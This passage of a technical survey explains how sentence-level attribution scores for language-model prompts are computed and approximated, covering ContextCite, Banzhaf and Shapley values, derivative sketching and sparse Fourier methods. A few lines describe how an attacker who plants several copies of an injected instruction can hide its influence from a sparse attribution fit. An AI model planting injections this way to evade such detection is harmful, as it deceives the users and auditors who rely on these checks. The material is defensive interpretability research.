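The second technique uses a smaller model from the same family to compute how probable the large model's response is with each sentence removed from the prompt. On HotpotQA, the sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. The correlation was 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

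The third technique uses the small model only to choose candidate sentences. The large model then rescores the top sentences in a prompt that contains only them. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept ten sentences out of about 41, its selections included 85 percent of the sentences with unusually high scores under the large model.

The table lists Liu and colleagues' formulas and their values for the 400-sentence prompt. $P'$ is the size of the small model, $H$ is the number of sentences per paragraph, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the fractions of sentences and paragraphs kept.

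| Technique | Operations | Settings | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | $2PTd(d-1)$ | 70B model | 23 minutes |
| Prefix caching | $PTd(d-1)$ | 70B model | 12 minutes |
| Paragraphs first | $2PTd\bigl[(\beta^2+\frac{1}{H})d-\beta-1\bigr]$ | 4 of 80 paragraphs kept | 4.7 minutes |
| Small model | $2P'Td(d-1)$ | 8B model | 2.7 minutes |
| Small model, then rescoring | $2PTd\bigl[(\alpha^2+\frac{P'}{P})d-\alpha-\frac{P'}{P}\bigr]$ | 8B model, 20 sentences kept | 2.7 minutes |

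Rescoring adds only about three seconds here, because the shortened prompts contain 19 sentences each. Liu and colleagues point out that combining the techniques multiplies their speedups. Scoring paragraphs first, using a 1-billion-parameter model with prefix caching, would take about two seconds for this prompt, which is less than the 70-billion-parameter model takes to process it once. The theoretical speedup is 700-fold.

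In the experiments, the largest speedups were more than 300-fold. At that speed, attribution could be 30 times faster than generating the response, which took 18 to 52 GPU-seconds on average, depending on the dataset. The tests covered about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as the large models. For Llama, AttriBoT came closer to the exact leave-one-out ranking than any other method that took a similar amount of time. For Qwen, the one exception was adding up attention weights, which did unusually well. Small models from a different family than the large model, such as Mistral 7B for Llama, worked somewhat less well.

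The prompts were fairly short, averaging 1,249 to 4,116 tokens. Liu and colleagues shortened or excluded the longest ones because exact leave-one-out scores would have taken too long to compute. The comparison with ContextCite favors AttriBoT because it judged both methods against leave-one-out scores. ContextCite fits its scores to prompts with about half of the text missing, so they would differ from leave-one-out scores even with unlimited computation.

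They also report that a 300-fold speedup reduced mean average precision by only 10 percent. Mean average precision here measures agreement with the sentences that human annotators marked as important in HotpotQA, so the result shows that the method still finds relevant evidence, but not that its scores are within 10 percent of the large model's.

### Why the speedup does not carry over to Shapley values

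AttriBoT's speedup is relative to exact leave-one-out, which needs about a fiftieth as much computation as 100 permutations on the 400-sentence prompt. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores, so even a perfect version would give B and C zero in the contract game. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the prompt first, which works only if the software can detect them.

Of the four techniques, only prefix caching transfers to Shapley sampling without changing the result. Scoring paragraphs first can discard duplicated evidence, as in the searches described earlier. Using a small model would reduce the compute for each Shapley run, but the correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 were measured on prompts with a single sentence missing. Shapley values also depend on nearly empty prompts, where the model has to rely on what it learned in training. A large model may be able to name the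 capital of Australia without the passage when a small one can't. The passage would then get a high score with the small model, even though it hardly affects the large model's answer.

### Small models as stand-ins for KernelSHAP

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) directly tested small models on a Shapley method. It computed explanations with KernelSHAP and with LIME, a similar regression method with different weights, using 1,000 masked inputs each. The 12 models ranged from Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.

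The procedure checks a small model in two stages before using its explanations in place of a large model's. The first stage, run once per task, compares explanations from both models on up to 50 inputs. It accepts the small model only if a statistical test shows, at a 99 percent confidence level, that its explanations have at least 90 percent of the fidelity of the large model's. Fidelity here means how often the fitted surrogate correctly predicts the large model's output on masked inputs. The second stage runs for every new input. If the two models give different answers, the procedure uses the large model for that input.

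For GPT-4o with KernelSHAP, the best small model available through a paid interface cut the cost by a factor of 10.3 on movie-review sentences, 8.2 on search questions and 4.8 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. These figures include the cost of the checks and of the inputs sent back to GPT-4o. The saving on MMLU was probably smaller because the models disagreed more often. Across tasks and both methods, 98.9 percent of the small models that passed the first stage met the 90 percent standard.

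When the output is a label, two surrogates can predict the same labels while dividing the credit differently, so a fidelity of 90 percent doesn't mean that the Shapley values agree to within 10 percent. The difference can matter in practice, as in a test of prompt compression by Liu, Yu and colleagues. They removed the lowest-scored worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts for as long as it kept 90 percent of its original performance. On average over eight tasks, they could remove 60 percent of the examples using scores from GPT-4o itself and 55 percent using scores from a small model, which they describe as 91.7 percent of the large model's result. But they could remove 46 percent by choosing examples at random, so the small model's scores achieved about two thirds of GPT-4o's improvement over random removal.

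The small model did better at finding harmful examples than at compression, which depends on ranking many examples with similar effects. Finding examples that clearly hurt the answer requires only the sign of each score. An attack had pushed GPT-4o's accuracy on movie reviews below 80 percent. Removing every example with a negative score raised it to 94.0 percent with the small model's scores and 94.2 percent with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1 percent for random removal. Liu, Yu and colleagues expect small models to match large ones less closely on difficult reasoning, so more inputs would have to go back to the large model and the savings would shrink.

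## Fitting a linear model or sketching derivatives

Ordinary regression needs at least about one mask per player, even if each run takes little compute. Using fewer masks requires an assumption about $v$. If only a few sentences affect the response, a regression that favors scores of zero can identify them from a few dozen masks. If $v$ changes smoothly as the model gradually stops attending to a sentence, derivatives at the full prompt provide information about every deletion at once.

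### ContextCite

The 2024 method ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, assumes that few sentences matter. It draws $n$ random masks, keeping each sentence with probability 1/2, and deletes the removed sentences. For each mask $z_k$, it runs the model to get the probability $p_k$ of the original response and converts it to the log-odds $y_k$, because probabilities are awkward to fit with a linear function that can go below 0 or above 1. It then fits a linear surrogate with a LASSO, a regression that penalizes the absolute size of the weights:

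$$\min_{b,\,w}\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(y_k - b - w\cdot z_k\bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|.$$

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and the remaining weights are the scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always set $\lambda$ to 0.01. In one of their examples, Llama 3 70B answered that Steven Wilson had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The sentence with the album's release date scored 7.96, so in the surrogate, keeping that sentence multiplies the odds of the response by about 2,900.

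To find out how many context sentences usually matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted each one separately and counted those whose removal changed the probability of a response sentence by a factor of two or more. For 95 percent of response sentences, they counted at most 11 in news articles and at most 6 in Wikipedia articles, although some of these articles had hundreds of sentences. A standard result on sparse regression then implies that on the order of $k \log d$ masks are enough when $k$ of the $d$ sentences matter. Doubling $d$ from 400 to 800 raises $\log d$ by only 12 percent. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the response.

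The count probably understates $k$ for prompts that contain repeated information. It is based on deleting one part at a time, so neither copy of the contract's signing date would count as relevant.

On the 400-sentence prompt, 32 masks would take about 56 GPU-seconds and 256 masks about 7.5 minutes, compared with 23 minutes for leave-one-out. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 masks take 32 times as much compute as generating the response. By operation count, it is closer to 16 times as much, because the average mask removes half the text. The surrogate applies to a single prompt, so each new prompt needs new masks, although Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry later trained one that works across prompts.

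### How ContextCite compares with other methods

The main tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarize) and TyDi QA (questions about a whole Wikipedia article). Llama 3 8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini generated the responses. The baselines were leave-one-out, summed attention weights, the size of the gradient at each source's tokens, and the embedding similarity between the source and the response sentence.

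With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat all four baselines on both the top-k drop (for $k$ of 1, 3 and 5) and the linear datamodeling score. Using up to 256 masks could improve the results further. Attention weights came close to ContextCite with Llama but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

ContextCite has an advantage over leave-one-out on the linear datamodeling score, because the score tests predictions on random masks and ContextCite is fitted to random masks. That advantage is only weak evidence of how well it predicts the effect of single deletions. Many of the prompts were also short. The CNN DailyMail articles averaged 32 sentences, so using 32 masks saved almost no runs compared with leave-one-out. TyDi QA, with an average of 166 sentences and a maximum of 872, is a much better test of whether sparsity helps.

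ContextCite was also tested with single words as players on DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning over a paragraph. It still matched or beat the baselines, but its linear datamodeling scores were lower than with sentences as players. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many individual words, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do. Both would make a sparse linear surrogate less accurate.

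ContextCite was also tested on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the context. It ranked the injected text first more than 95 percent of the time. The two test sets for Phi-3-mini were small. One had 20 handwritten attacks, and the other had 22 found by automated search.

### What an unpenalized fit estimates

Without the penalty, the distribution of the masks determines what a linear fit estimates. In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) proved that least squares over all masks, weighted equally, gives exactly the Banzhaf values. For any two players, the four combinations of keeping and removing them are equally common, so the fitted scores don't affect one another. Each player's score is therefore the average of $v$ over the masks that keep the player, minus the average over the masks that remove it.

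In the contract game, $v$ averages 3/4 over the four masks that keep passage A and 0 over the four that remove it, so A scores 3/4. For B and C, the two averages are 1/2 and 1/4, so each scores 1/4. These are the Banzhaf values from the first section. The fitted constant is −1/4, so the surrogate predicts −1/4 for the empty prompt, although the true value is 0.

KernelSHAP does not allow this, because its surrogate must match $v$ on the empty and the full prompt. Covert and Lee write this as two constraints, which in the contract game make the constant 0 and the sum of the scores 1. Let $b$ be the score of B, which by symmetry is also the score of C, so that A gets $1 - 2b$. The six remaining masks all have the same weight, and their squared errors add up to

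$$(1-2b)^2 + 2b^2 + 2b^2 + (2b)^2 = 1 - 4b + 12b^2.$$

The terms come from A alone, from B and C each alone, from AB and AC, and from BC. The sum is smallest at $b = 1/6$, which gives the Shapley values of 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

| Fit over all eight masks | Constant | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, equal weights | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
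| LASSO, $\lambda = 0.01$ | −0.19 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| LASSO, $\lambda = 0.0625$ | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With three players, the constraints account for the whole difference between the Banzhaf and Shapley values. In larger games, KernelSHAP's weights also contribute, because nearly all uniformly drawn masks keep about half the players. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) avoids this concentration when training surrogate models by first drawing the number of players to keep, with all sizes equally likely. ContextCite draws its masks uniformly, so its scores estimate Banzhaf values of the log-odds, though the penalty shrinks the estimates toward zero.

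Cohen-Wang and colleagues also compared ContextCite with KernelSHAP and found that ContextCite's top-ranked sentences had a larger effect on the response, particularly with few masks. The comparison tests how well each method finds influential sentences, not how well it estimates Shapley values. They describe the KernelSHAP version as a LASSO too, and a penalized fit may not return Shapley values even when it includes every mask.

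Without the sparsity assumption, regression needs many more masks. Liu, Witter and colleagues used 20 masks per player in their main comparison, on eight tabular datasets with 8 to 241 features. On the largest, the median squared error of their regression, relative to the size of the true Banzhaf values, was 0.0012, compared with 0.0155 for ordinary sampling. At 20 masks per player, the 400-sentence prompt would need 8,000 masks and about 3.9 GPU-hours, which is a fifth of the time needed for 100 permutations but 250 times the time needed for 32 masks.

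### Two passages with the same content

The predictors in this LASSO fit are the entries of the mask, which are independent even when two passages match word for word. Over all masks, the penalty therefore shrinks each score toward zero separately, by $4\lambda$ in the formula above, stopping at zero. The common warning that the LASSO keeps one of two nearly identical predictors and drops the other doesn't apply to duplicate passages in this case.

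With $\lambda = 0.01$, B and C both fall from 0.25 to 0.21. At $\lambda = 0.0625$ both reach zero, while A still scores 0.50. If the prompt contained the signing date only once, that passage would start at 0.50, and removing it would take a penalty twice as large. The penalty therefore shrinks both copies equally but eliminates them more easily than it would a single passage. In a small sample of masks, the copies' estimated scores also differ by chance, so the LASSO may keep one and drop the other.

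More copies make this worse. Suppose an attacker plants the same instruction in five passages and one copy is enough to change the answer. A random mask removes all five one time in 32. With 32 masks, there is a 36 percent chance that none removes all five, and then the results contain no evidence that the instruction matters. Each copy's Banzhaf value is 1/16, compared with a Shapley value of 1/5. This probably helps explain why ContextCite was less precise than Shapley sampling with 20 permutations in the tests by Wang and colleagues, who planted each instruction five times.

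*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) treats splitting credit among redundant passages as a structural failure of attribution methods based on marginal contributions. It adds partial or near-duplicate copies of retrieved passages to a prompt and measures whether the credit is split across them or stays on one. Keeping the credit on one passage seems better for a reader who wants a single citation, but it would hide the other copies from someone who wants to delete them all, and it would violate symmetry.

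Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest checking its predictions on a few held-out masks. A surrogate with interaction terms can represent the overlap directly but has more unknowns to fit.

### Replacing deletions with derivatives

The sketching method that Liaw and colleagues published in November 2026 estimates leave-one-out scores without assuming that most of them are zero. It replaces the mask with *downweights*, numbers from 0 to 1 that specify how strongly to suppress each player. A downweight of 0 keeps the player and 1 removes it, the reverse of a mask. In every attention head and layer, the method multiplies the exponentiated attention score of each token in player $i$ by $1 - w_i$, then rescales the attention weights so that they add up to 1 again. Setting $w_i = 1$ blocks all attention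 to player $i$.

Let $\phi(w)$ be the log-probability of the fixed response under downweights $w$. Its Taylor expansion around the full prompt, where every downweight is 0, is

$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + \sum_i T_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} w_i w_j + \sum_{i,j,k} T_{ijk} w_i w_j w_k + \dots$$

Removing only player $i$ means setting $w_i$ to 1 and the other downweights to 0. Every term that involves another player then vanishes, which leaves $\phi(0) + T_i + T_{ii} + T_{iii} + \dots$

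The contract game has only yes-or-no values, but one smooth version of it is

$$(1-w_A)(1-w_B w_C) = 1 - w_A - w_B w_C + w_A w_B w_C.$$

Setting $w_A$ to 1 lowers this from 1 to 0. Setting only $w_B$ or only $w_C$ to 1 changes nothing. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 1, 0 and 0, as before.

One backward pass through the model gives all the first-order coefficients $T_i$. The second-order coefficients are harder to compute because there is one for every pair of players. With 10,000 tokens as players, the full table has 100 million entries, but leave-one-out requires only the 10,000 on the diagonal.

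A random *sketch* estimates the diagonal without computing the full table. The software assigns each player a random sign $g_i$, either +1 or −1, and calculates how the gradient changes in the direction $g$. Apart from a factor of 2, the change for player $i$ is $\sum_j T_{ij} g_j$. Multiplying this by $g_i$ turns the diagonal term into $T_{ii}$, because $g_i^2 = 1$. The other terms are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they average to zero over many sketches. In the contract game, a single sketch gives B either 1/2 or −1/2, and the average is the correct value of 0.

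Random signs don't work for the third order and above, because squares such as $g_j^2$ are always positive and don't cancel. The method uses complex Gaussian numbers instead, whose squares average to zero. From one random direction $g$, it estimates player $i$'s order-$r$ term as

$$\operatorname{Re}\frac{c_{i,r}(g)\,\bar{g}_i^{\,r-1}}{(r-1)!}, \qquad c_{i,r}(g) = \sum_{j_2,\dots,j_r} T_{i j_2 \dots j_r}\, g_{j_2}\cdots g_{j_r},$$

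where $\bar{g}_i$ is the complex conjugate of $g_i$. The software gets $c_{i,r}$ for all players and all orders up to a chosen limit in one evaluation, by differentiating the gradient calculation repeatedly in the direction $g$. It then averages several sketches after discarding the most extreme values, and adds up the orders. For the players whose estimates appear noisiest, it performs the deletion exactly.

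### The stability condition and the bounds

The accuracy guarantee depends on a condition called *stability*, which requires the higher-order coefficients to shrink quickly. Let $\|T^{(r)}\|_F$ be the square root of the sum of the squares of all order-$r$ coefficients. The function $\phi$ is stable if, for every $B > 0$ and every order $r \geq 1$,

$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F \leq \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r},$$

where $\alpha(B)$ does not grow with the number of players. Liaw and colleagues prove that, with probability 0.99, every estimate is then within $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4)$ of the true value after

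$$O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

evaluation calls. This number does not depend on the length of the prompt. The noise in a player's estimate depends on the size of the coefficients that involve that player, and stability limits the sum of their squares over all players. Only a limited number of players can therefore have noisy estimates, and the method handles those with exact deletions. An earlier approach, which sketches $\phi$ itself instead of its gradient, needs on the order of $\log(d)/\varepsilon^2$ calls for $d$ players, ignoring smaller factors.

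They also prove a matching lower bound, using functions with only second-order terms. For these functions, each call reveals little more than the table of coefficients multiplied by one or two chosen vectors. If the table is random and there are too few calls, at least one diagonal entry is likely to remain too uncertain to estimate within the required error. This is a worst-case bound for methods that can only request function values and derivatives of this kind, so a method that exploits the structure of a particular language model could still do better.

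The bound omits large constants. With the settings in the proof, achieving an $\varepsilon$ of 1/16 with probability 0.99 takes about 19,500 calls. When the prompt has fewer players than that, the algorithm deletes each one in turn, so it would save no calls on the 400 sentences or even on the 10,000 tokens. Constants in proofs are often far larger than necessary, and fewer sketches may work well in practice, but the guarantee would no longer apply. A call also takes more computation than a forward pass, because it includes a backward pass and higher derivatives in complex arithmetic.

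Experiments are needed to determine whether language models are stable in this sense. A response that depends on a few facts probably meets the condition more easily than a summary that combines material from the whole text. If every pair among $d$ sentences had a second-order coefficient of the same size, $\|T^{(2)}\|_F$ and the error bound would both grow in proportion to $d$.

### The test on Llama 3.2 1B

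Liaw and colleagues tried the method on one prompt with Llama 3.2 1B. The prompt had 12 short passages. The seventh stated that a new ceramic coating turns blue when heated, and the question asked for the color. The other 11 passages were irrelevant. The gradient ranked the seventh passage first, so they measured its effect exactly, by deleting it, and applied the sketches to the other 11 with the seventh still in the prompt. They ran 128 trials of eight sketches each and computed Taylor terms up to the fourth order.

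The estimated size of the coefficients fell from each order to the next, as stability requires. For the four passages shown in the results, sketching the gradient gave a smaller standard deviation than sketching $\phi$ with the same number of sketches. The method's estimate of its noise stayed above the measured noise, which is useful because the estimate determines which players get an exact deletion.

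The paper describes its experiments as "extremely minimal" and a proof of concept, and notes that deleting all 12 passages directly may be faster. The sketches never had to estimate a large effect, because exact deletion handled the only passage that contained the answer. The experiments also used only one prompt, so we can't tell from them whether $\alpha(4)$ stays constant as prompts get longer, which is what would make the method worthwhile.

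Even if longer tests succeed, the method needs access to the model's attention calculation and derivatives, so it can't explain a model available only through a paid interface, whereas ContextCite needs only the probability of a fixed response. Like leave-one-out scores, the sketches also handle duplicated evidence poorly. In the contract game, the term $-w_B w_C$ represents the loss of the answer when both dates are removed, but the method treats that term as noise to average away.

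## Finding interactions with sparse Fourier transforms and tree models

A linear surrogate has no term for the overlap between passages B and C, which contain the same date. Adding a term for every pair and triple of players could capture it, but 400 sentences have 79,800 pairs and about 10.6 million triples, too many to estimate by ordinary regression. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 assume that only a few hundred of these terms matter and search for them without testing each one.

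### Writing v as a sum of parity functions

Each set of players $T$ has a *parity function*, which is 1 if a coalition contains an even number of $T$'s members and −1 if it contains an odd number. Any value function is a weighted sum of these functions:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}v(S).$$

The weights $F(T)$ are the *Fourier coefficients* of $v$. In the contract game, $v$ is 1 for AB, AC and ABC. All three coalitions contain A, so each contributes −1 to the sum for $T = \{A\}$, and $F(A) = -3/8$. Only AB and ABC contain B, so the sum for B is $-1+1-1$, and $F(B) = -1/8$. The full list is:

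| $T$ | ∅ | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F(T)$ | 3/8 | −3/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 |

A player's Banzhaf value is $-2F(\{i\})$, which gives 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 as before. Kang and colleagues derive the Shapley value from the same coefficients:

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ |T|\text{ odd}}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

For A, this is $-2(-\tfrac{3}{8}+\tfrac{1}{24}) = 2/3$. For B and C, it is $-2(-\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{1}{24}) = 1/6$.

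When all masks are equally likely, each squared coefficient, apart from the empty set's, is the variance in $v$ that its term explains. These squares add up to 15/64, and the three single-player terms contribute 11/64. The ratio is 0.73, which is why no additive surrogate could get a higher R-squared on this game.

This form has as many coefficients as there are coalitions, so it helps only if most of the coefficients are close to zero. Such a function is *sparse*, and it is also *low-degree* if its large coefficients all belong to small sets. If we add 97 irrelevant passages to the contract prompt, the function has $2^{100}$ coefficients, but only the same eight are nonzero, and none involves more than three players.

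### How SPEX chooses and decodes its masks

SPEX, from Kang and colleagues, designs its masks so that it can find the large coefficients from a small fraction of the coalitions. Its first step relies on *aliasing*, in which a small, structured set of runs yields sums of coefficients. For example, running the contract game on the empty prompt and on AB gives the values 0 and 1. Half their sum is 1/2, which is the total of the coefficients for ∅, C, AB and ABC. Subtracting the second value from the first and halving the result gives −1/2, which is the total for A, B, AC and BC.

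At full scale, SPEX draws eight random masks and forms all 256 combinations, where a combination keeps the players that appear in an odd number of the chosen masks. The 256 runs yield 256 sums of coefficients, and each coefficient falls into one of them more or less at random. If 80 coefficients are large, each has about a 73 percent chance of being the only large one in its sum. SPEX uses three independent sets of masks, so about 2 percent of the large coefficients share a sum with another large one in all three sets.

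To find which set of players a lone coefficient belongs to, SPEX flips some players in all 256 masks, removing them where present and adding them where absent. This *shift* reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains an odd number of the flipped players. In the small example, flipping A turns the two coalitions into A alone and B alone, which both have a value of 0, so both sums become 0. If a single coefficient had dominated a sum, the sum would have kept its size, and its sign would have changed only if that coefficient's set included A.

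Flipping each player separately would take as many shifts as there are players. SPEX needs fewer because it assumes that the sets are small. It uses an error-correcting code from digital communications, which locates a few wrong bits in a message by checking whether certain groups of bits have odd or even sums. Here the groups are the players to flip, and the wrong bits correspond to the members of $T$. The paper's settings allow for five errors in total, including any signs that SPEX misreads because of noise. The basic decoder can therefore identify a three-player interaction with two misread signs, but a five-player interaction only if every sign is right. SPEX also tries a few alternatives for the least certain signs.

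Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it averages the available estimates of the coefficient's size and subtracts the coefficient from the sums that contain it. This often leaves another large coefficient alone in its sum, so SPEX repeats these steps until it finds no new coefficients. Kang and colleagues call this stage message passing.

The number of masks is roughly $C \cdot 2^b \cdot t\log_2 n$ for $n$ players, with $C = 3$ sets of masks, $b = 8$ random masks to combine and $t = 5$ correctable errors. For 100 players, this is about 25,500 runs. The paper's actual number is 31,488, because the codes come in fixed sizes and the one that needs fewer shifts fits only 92 players.

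With 400 sentences, SPEX uses 35,328 masks. On the 70-billion-parameter model, that would take about 17 GPU-hours if the software deletes the removed text, almost as long as sampling 100 permutations. Kang and colleagues replaced removed text with a placeholder token, which keeps the prompts at full length and would roughly double the time. A prompt with 14 players or fewer has fewer coalitions than SPEX would use masks, so exact enumeration takes less computation.

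### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews and 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP. DistilBERT, a small classifier, rated the reviews, and Llama 3.2 3B answered the questions. The linear surrogate in the table uses estimated Banzhaf values.

| Task and players | Number of players | Coefficients found by SPEX | R-squared, SPEX | R-squared, linear |
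|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| | 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| | 256–511 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| | 32–63 | 79 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

SPEX beat the linear surrogate in every group, but on the longer question-answering prompts the lead was between 0.04 and 0.24. For 32 to 63 sentences, a regression on all pairs scored 0.59, slightly better than SPEX. That regression is impractical for much longer prompts because the number of pairs grows too quickly.

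In a removal test, each method chose the players it predicted would change the output most when removed. With 32 to 63 players, SPEX chose more influential players than any other method on DROP and HotpotQA, and did about as well as the pairwise methods on film reviews. With more players, it beat the methods that score each player separately. In one HotpotQA prompt of 128 sentences, the strongest three-player interaction it found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

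Kang and colleagues also gave Llama 3.2 3B the altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people and the final sentence warns that pulling the lever may be a strain. The model answered correctly 11.8 percent of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, which is surprising because the warning is a reason to choose the right answer. When Kang and colleagues removed the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 percent. This confirms that the sentence lowered the model's accuracy, though it doesn't test the individual interactions that SPEX reported.

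### Boosted trees in place of designed masks

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the codes with random masks and gradient-boosted decision trees. The trees predict $v$ by checking whether particular players are present, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones.

One small tree reproduces the contract game exactly. It first splits on A and predicts 0 if A is absent. If A is present, it splits on B and predicts 1 if B is also present. If B is absent, it splits on C and predicts 1 if C is present and 0 if not.

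ProxySPEX can compute the Fourier coefficients of such a tree from the bottom up. At each question about a player $i$, the average of the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients for sets without $i$, and half their difference, "absent" minus "present", gives the coefficients for the same sets with $i$ added. The question about C gives 1/2 for ∅ and −1/2 for C. The question about B gives 3/4 for ∅ and −1/4 each for B, C and BC. The question about A halves these four numbers and adds four more for the sets that contain A, which completes the table of eight coefficients. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees, keeps the largest and, if cross-validation favors it, refits them by regression.

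Trees suit *hierarchical* interactions, meaning that when a set of players has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. A tree splits on one player at a time, normally one whose presence makes a difference on its own. Splits further down can then find the other members of the interaction.

To test for hierarchy, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images until its R-squared exceeded 0.9. They listed the sets of players with the largest coefficients and removed one player at a time from each set. The smaller set was also on the list more than 80 percent of the time. The test used DistilBERT and CLIP, which matches images with text, and neither model writes answers. It covered only the interactions that SPEX had found.

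There is a mathematical reason to expect similar results for other models. If an answer requires all of $k$ facts, the Fourier form has a coefficient of size $1/2^k$ for every subset of those facts, so the interaction is hierarchical. The same holds for every nonempty subset if any one of $k$ copies of a fact is enough to answer.

A double negative can be an exception. In "Her acting never fails to impress", removing either "never" or "fails" makes the sentence negative, but removing both makes it roughly positive again. If the four ratings were exactly 1, −1, −1 and 1, only the pair would have a nonzero coefficient, and splitting on either word first would not improve a tree's fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a simulation, where boosted trees did poorly on ten random five-player interactions with no smaller ones.

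### The saving over SPEX

Butler and colleagues set the number of masks at 2, 4, 6 or 8 times $n\log_2 n$. This is about 1,300 to 5,300 masks for 100 players and about 6,900 to 27,700 for the 400-sentence prompt. The masks for that prompt would take about 3.4 to 13.4 GPU-hours if the software deletes the removed text.

On film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX reached the same R-squared as SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. It was only about three times faster overall with DistilBERT and five times faster with CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. With a large language model, the runs would take most of the time, so ProxySPEX should be closer to ten times faster.

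The tests also included 50 HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences and 50 DROP prompts of 256 to 512 words. The paper's main text lists 8-billion-parameter Llama models for these, but the appendix lists a 3-billion-parameter one. Across the four datasets, ProxySPEX's R-squared was roughly 15 to 25 percent higher than that of a LASSO without interactions. The LASSO stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. SPEX competed with the LASSO only at the larger mask budgets. ProxySPEX also found more influential players in the removal test on all four datasets.

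### Correcting the trees' errors

ProxySPEX calculates scores for the trees, which may differ from the scores for the language model. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues released in May 2026, adds a correction. Because Shapley values are linear, they split exactly into two parts, where $\hat v$ is the trees' prediction:

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(\hat v)+\phi_i(v-\hat v).$$

ProxySHAP computes the first part exactly and estimates the second from the trees' errors on the masks it has already run.

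For the first part, it goes directly from the trees to the scores without computing Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow as $4^h$ for a tree of depth $h$. Each path through a tree ends in a leaf with a fixed prediction $c$. A coalition reaches that leaf if it contains all of a set $R$ of $r$ players and none of a set $L$ of $\ell$ players. For Shapley values, the general formula in the paper reduces to

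$$\phi_i = c\,\frac{(r-1)!\,\ell!}{(r+\ell)!}\ \text{ for } i\in R,\qquad \phi_i=-c\,\frac{r!\,(\ell-1)!}{(r+\ell)!}\ \text{ for } i\in L.$$

The first fraction is the probability that, in a random order, $i$ arrives after the rest of $R$ and before all of $L$. In the contract tree, one leaf with a prediction of 1 requires A and B, which gives each of them 1/2. The other requires A and C to be present and B to be absent, which gives A and C 1/6 each and B −1/3. The totals are 2/3 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/6 for C. In timing tests on nine tabular datasets, this method was usually from 2 to more than 10,000 times as fast as using the Fourier coefficients.

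The correction removes the trees' bias but adds noise, because it is estimated from a random sample. For single players, the upper bound on its variance grows only with the logarithm of the number of players, $n$. For interactions among $k$ players, the bound grows as $n^{k-1}$, so with 400 sentences it is proportional to 400 for pairs and 160,000 for triples. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend correcting interaction scores mainly when there are fewer than 30 players or when the number of masks is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. In their tabular tests, the correction could improve pair scores with up to 90 players, given enough masks, but it made triple scores worse with more than 30. Someone who wants only a Shapley value for each sentence can usually apply it safely.

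In a comparison with earlier estimators on 54 datasets, ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error for interactions among two or three players. But 46 of the datasets are tabular, and in 24 of those the model being explained is made of boosted trees, which makes it easier for a tree surrogate to match. Those 24 include every dataset with more than 1,000 players. The language tests used DistilBERT on film reviews, so they don't show how well ProxySHAP works on long prompts.

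In a test closer to language models, Thies and colleagues explained how CLIP matched 200 images with their captions, treating about 60 to 72 image patches and words as players. ProxySHAP's pair scores ranked the players better than those from ProxySPEX or a regression designed for this task. The correction took about ten times as long here and did not improve the result.

The tree settings also matter. With more than 1,000 players, 2,000 trees with a maximum depth of 3 did much better than the software's default of 100 trees with a depth of 6. With moderate numbers of players, the shallow trees helped mainly when there were few masks.

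### Why OddSHAP ignores half of v

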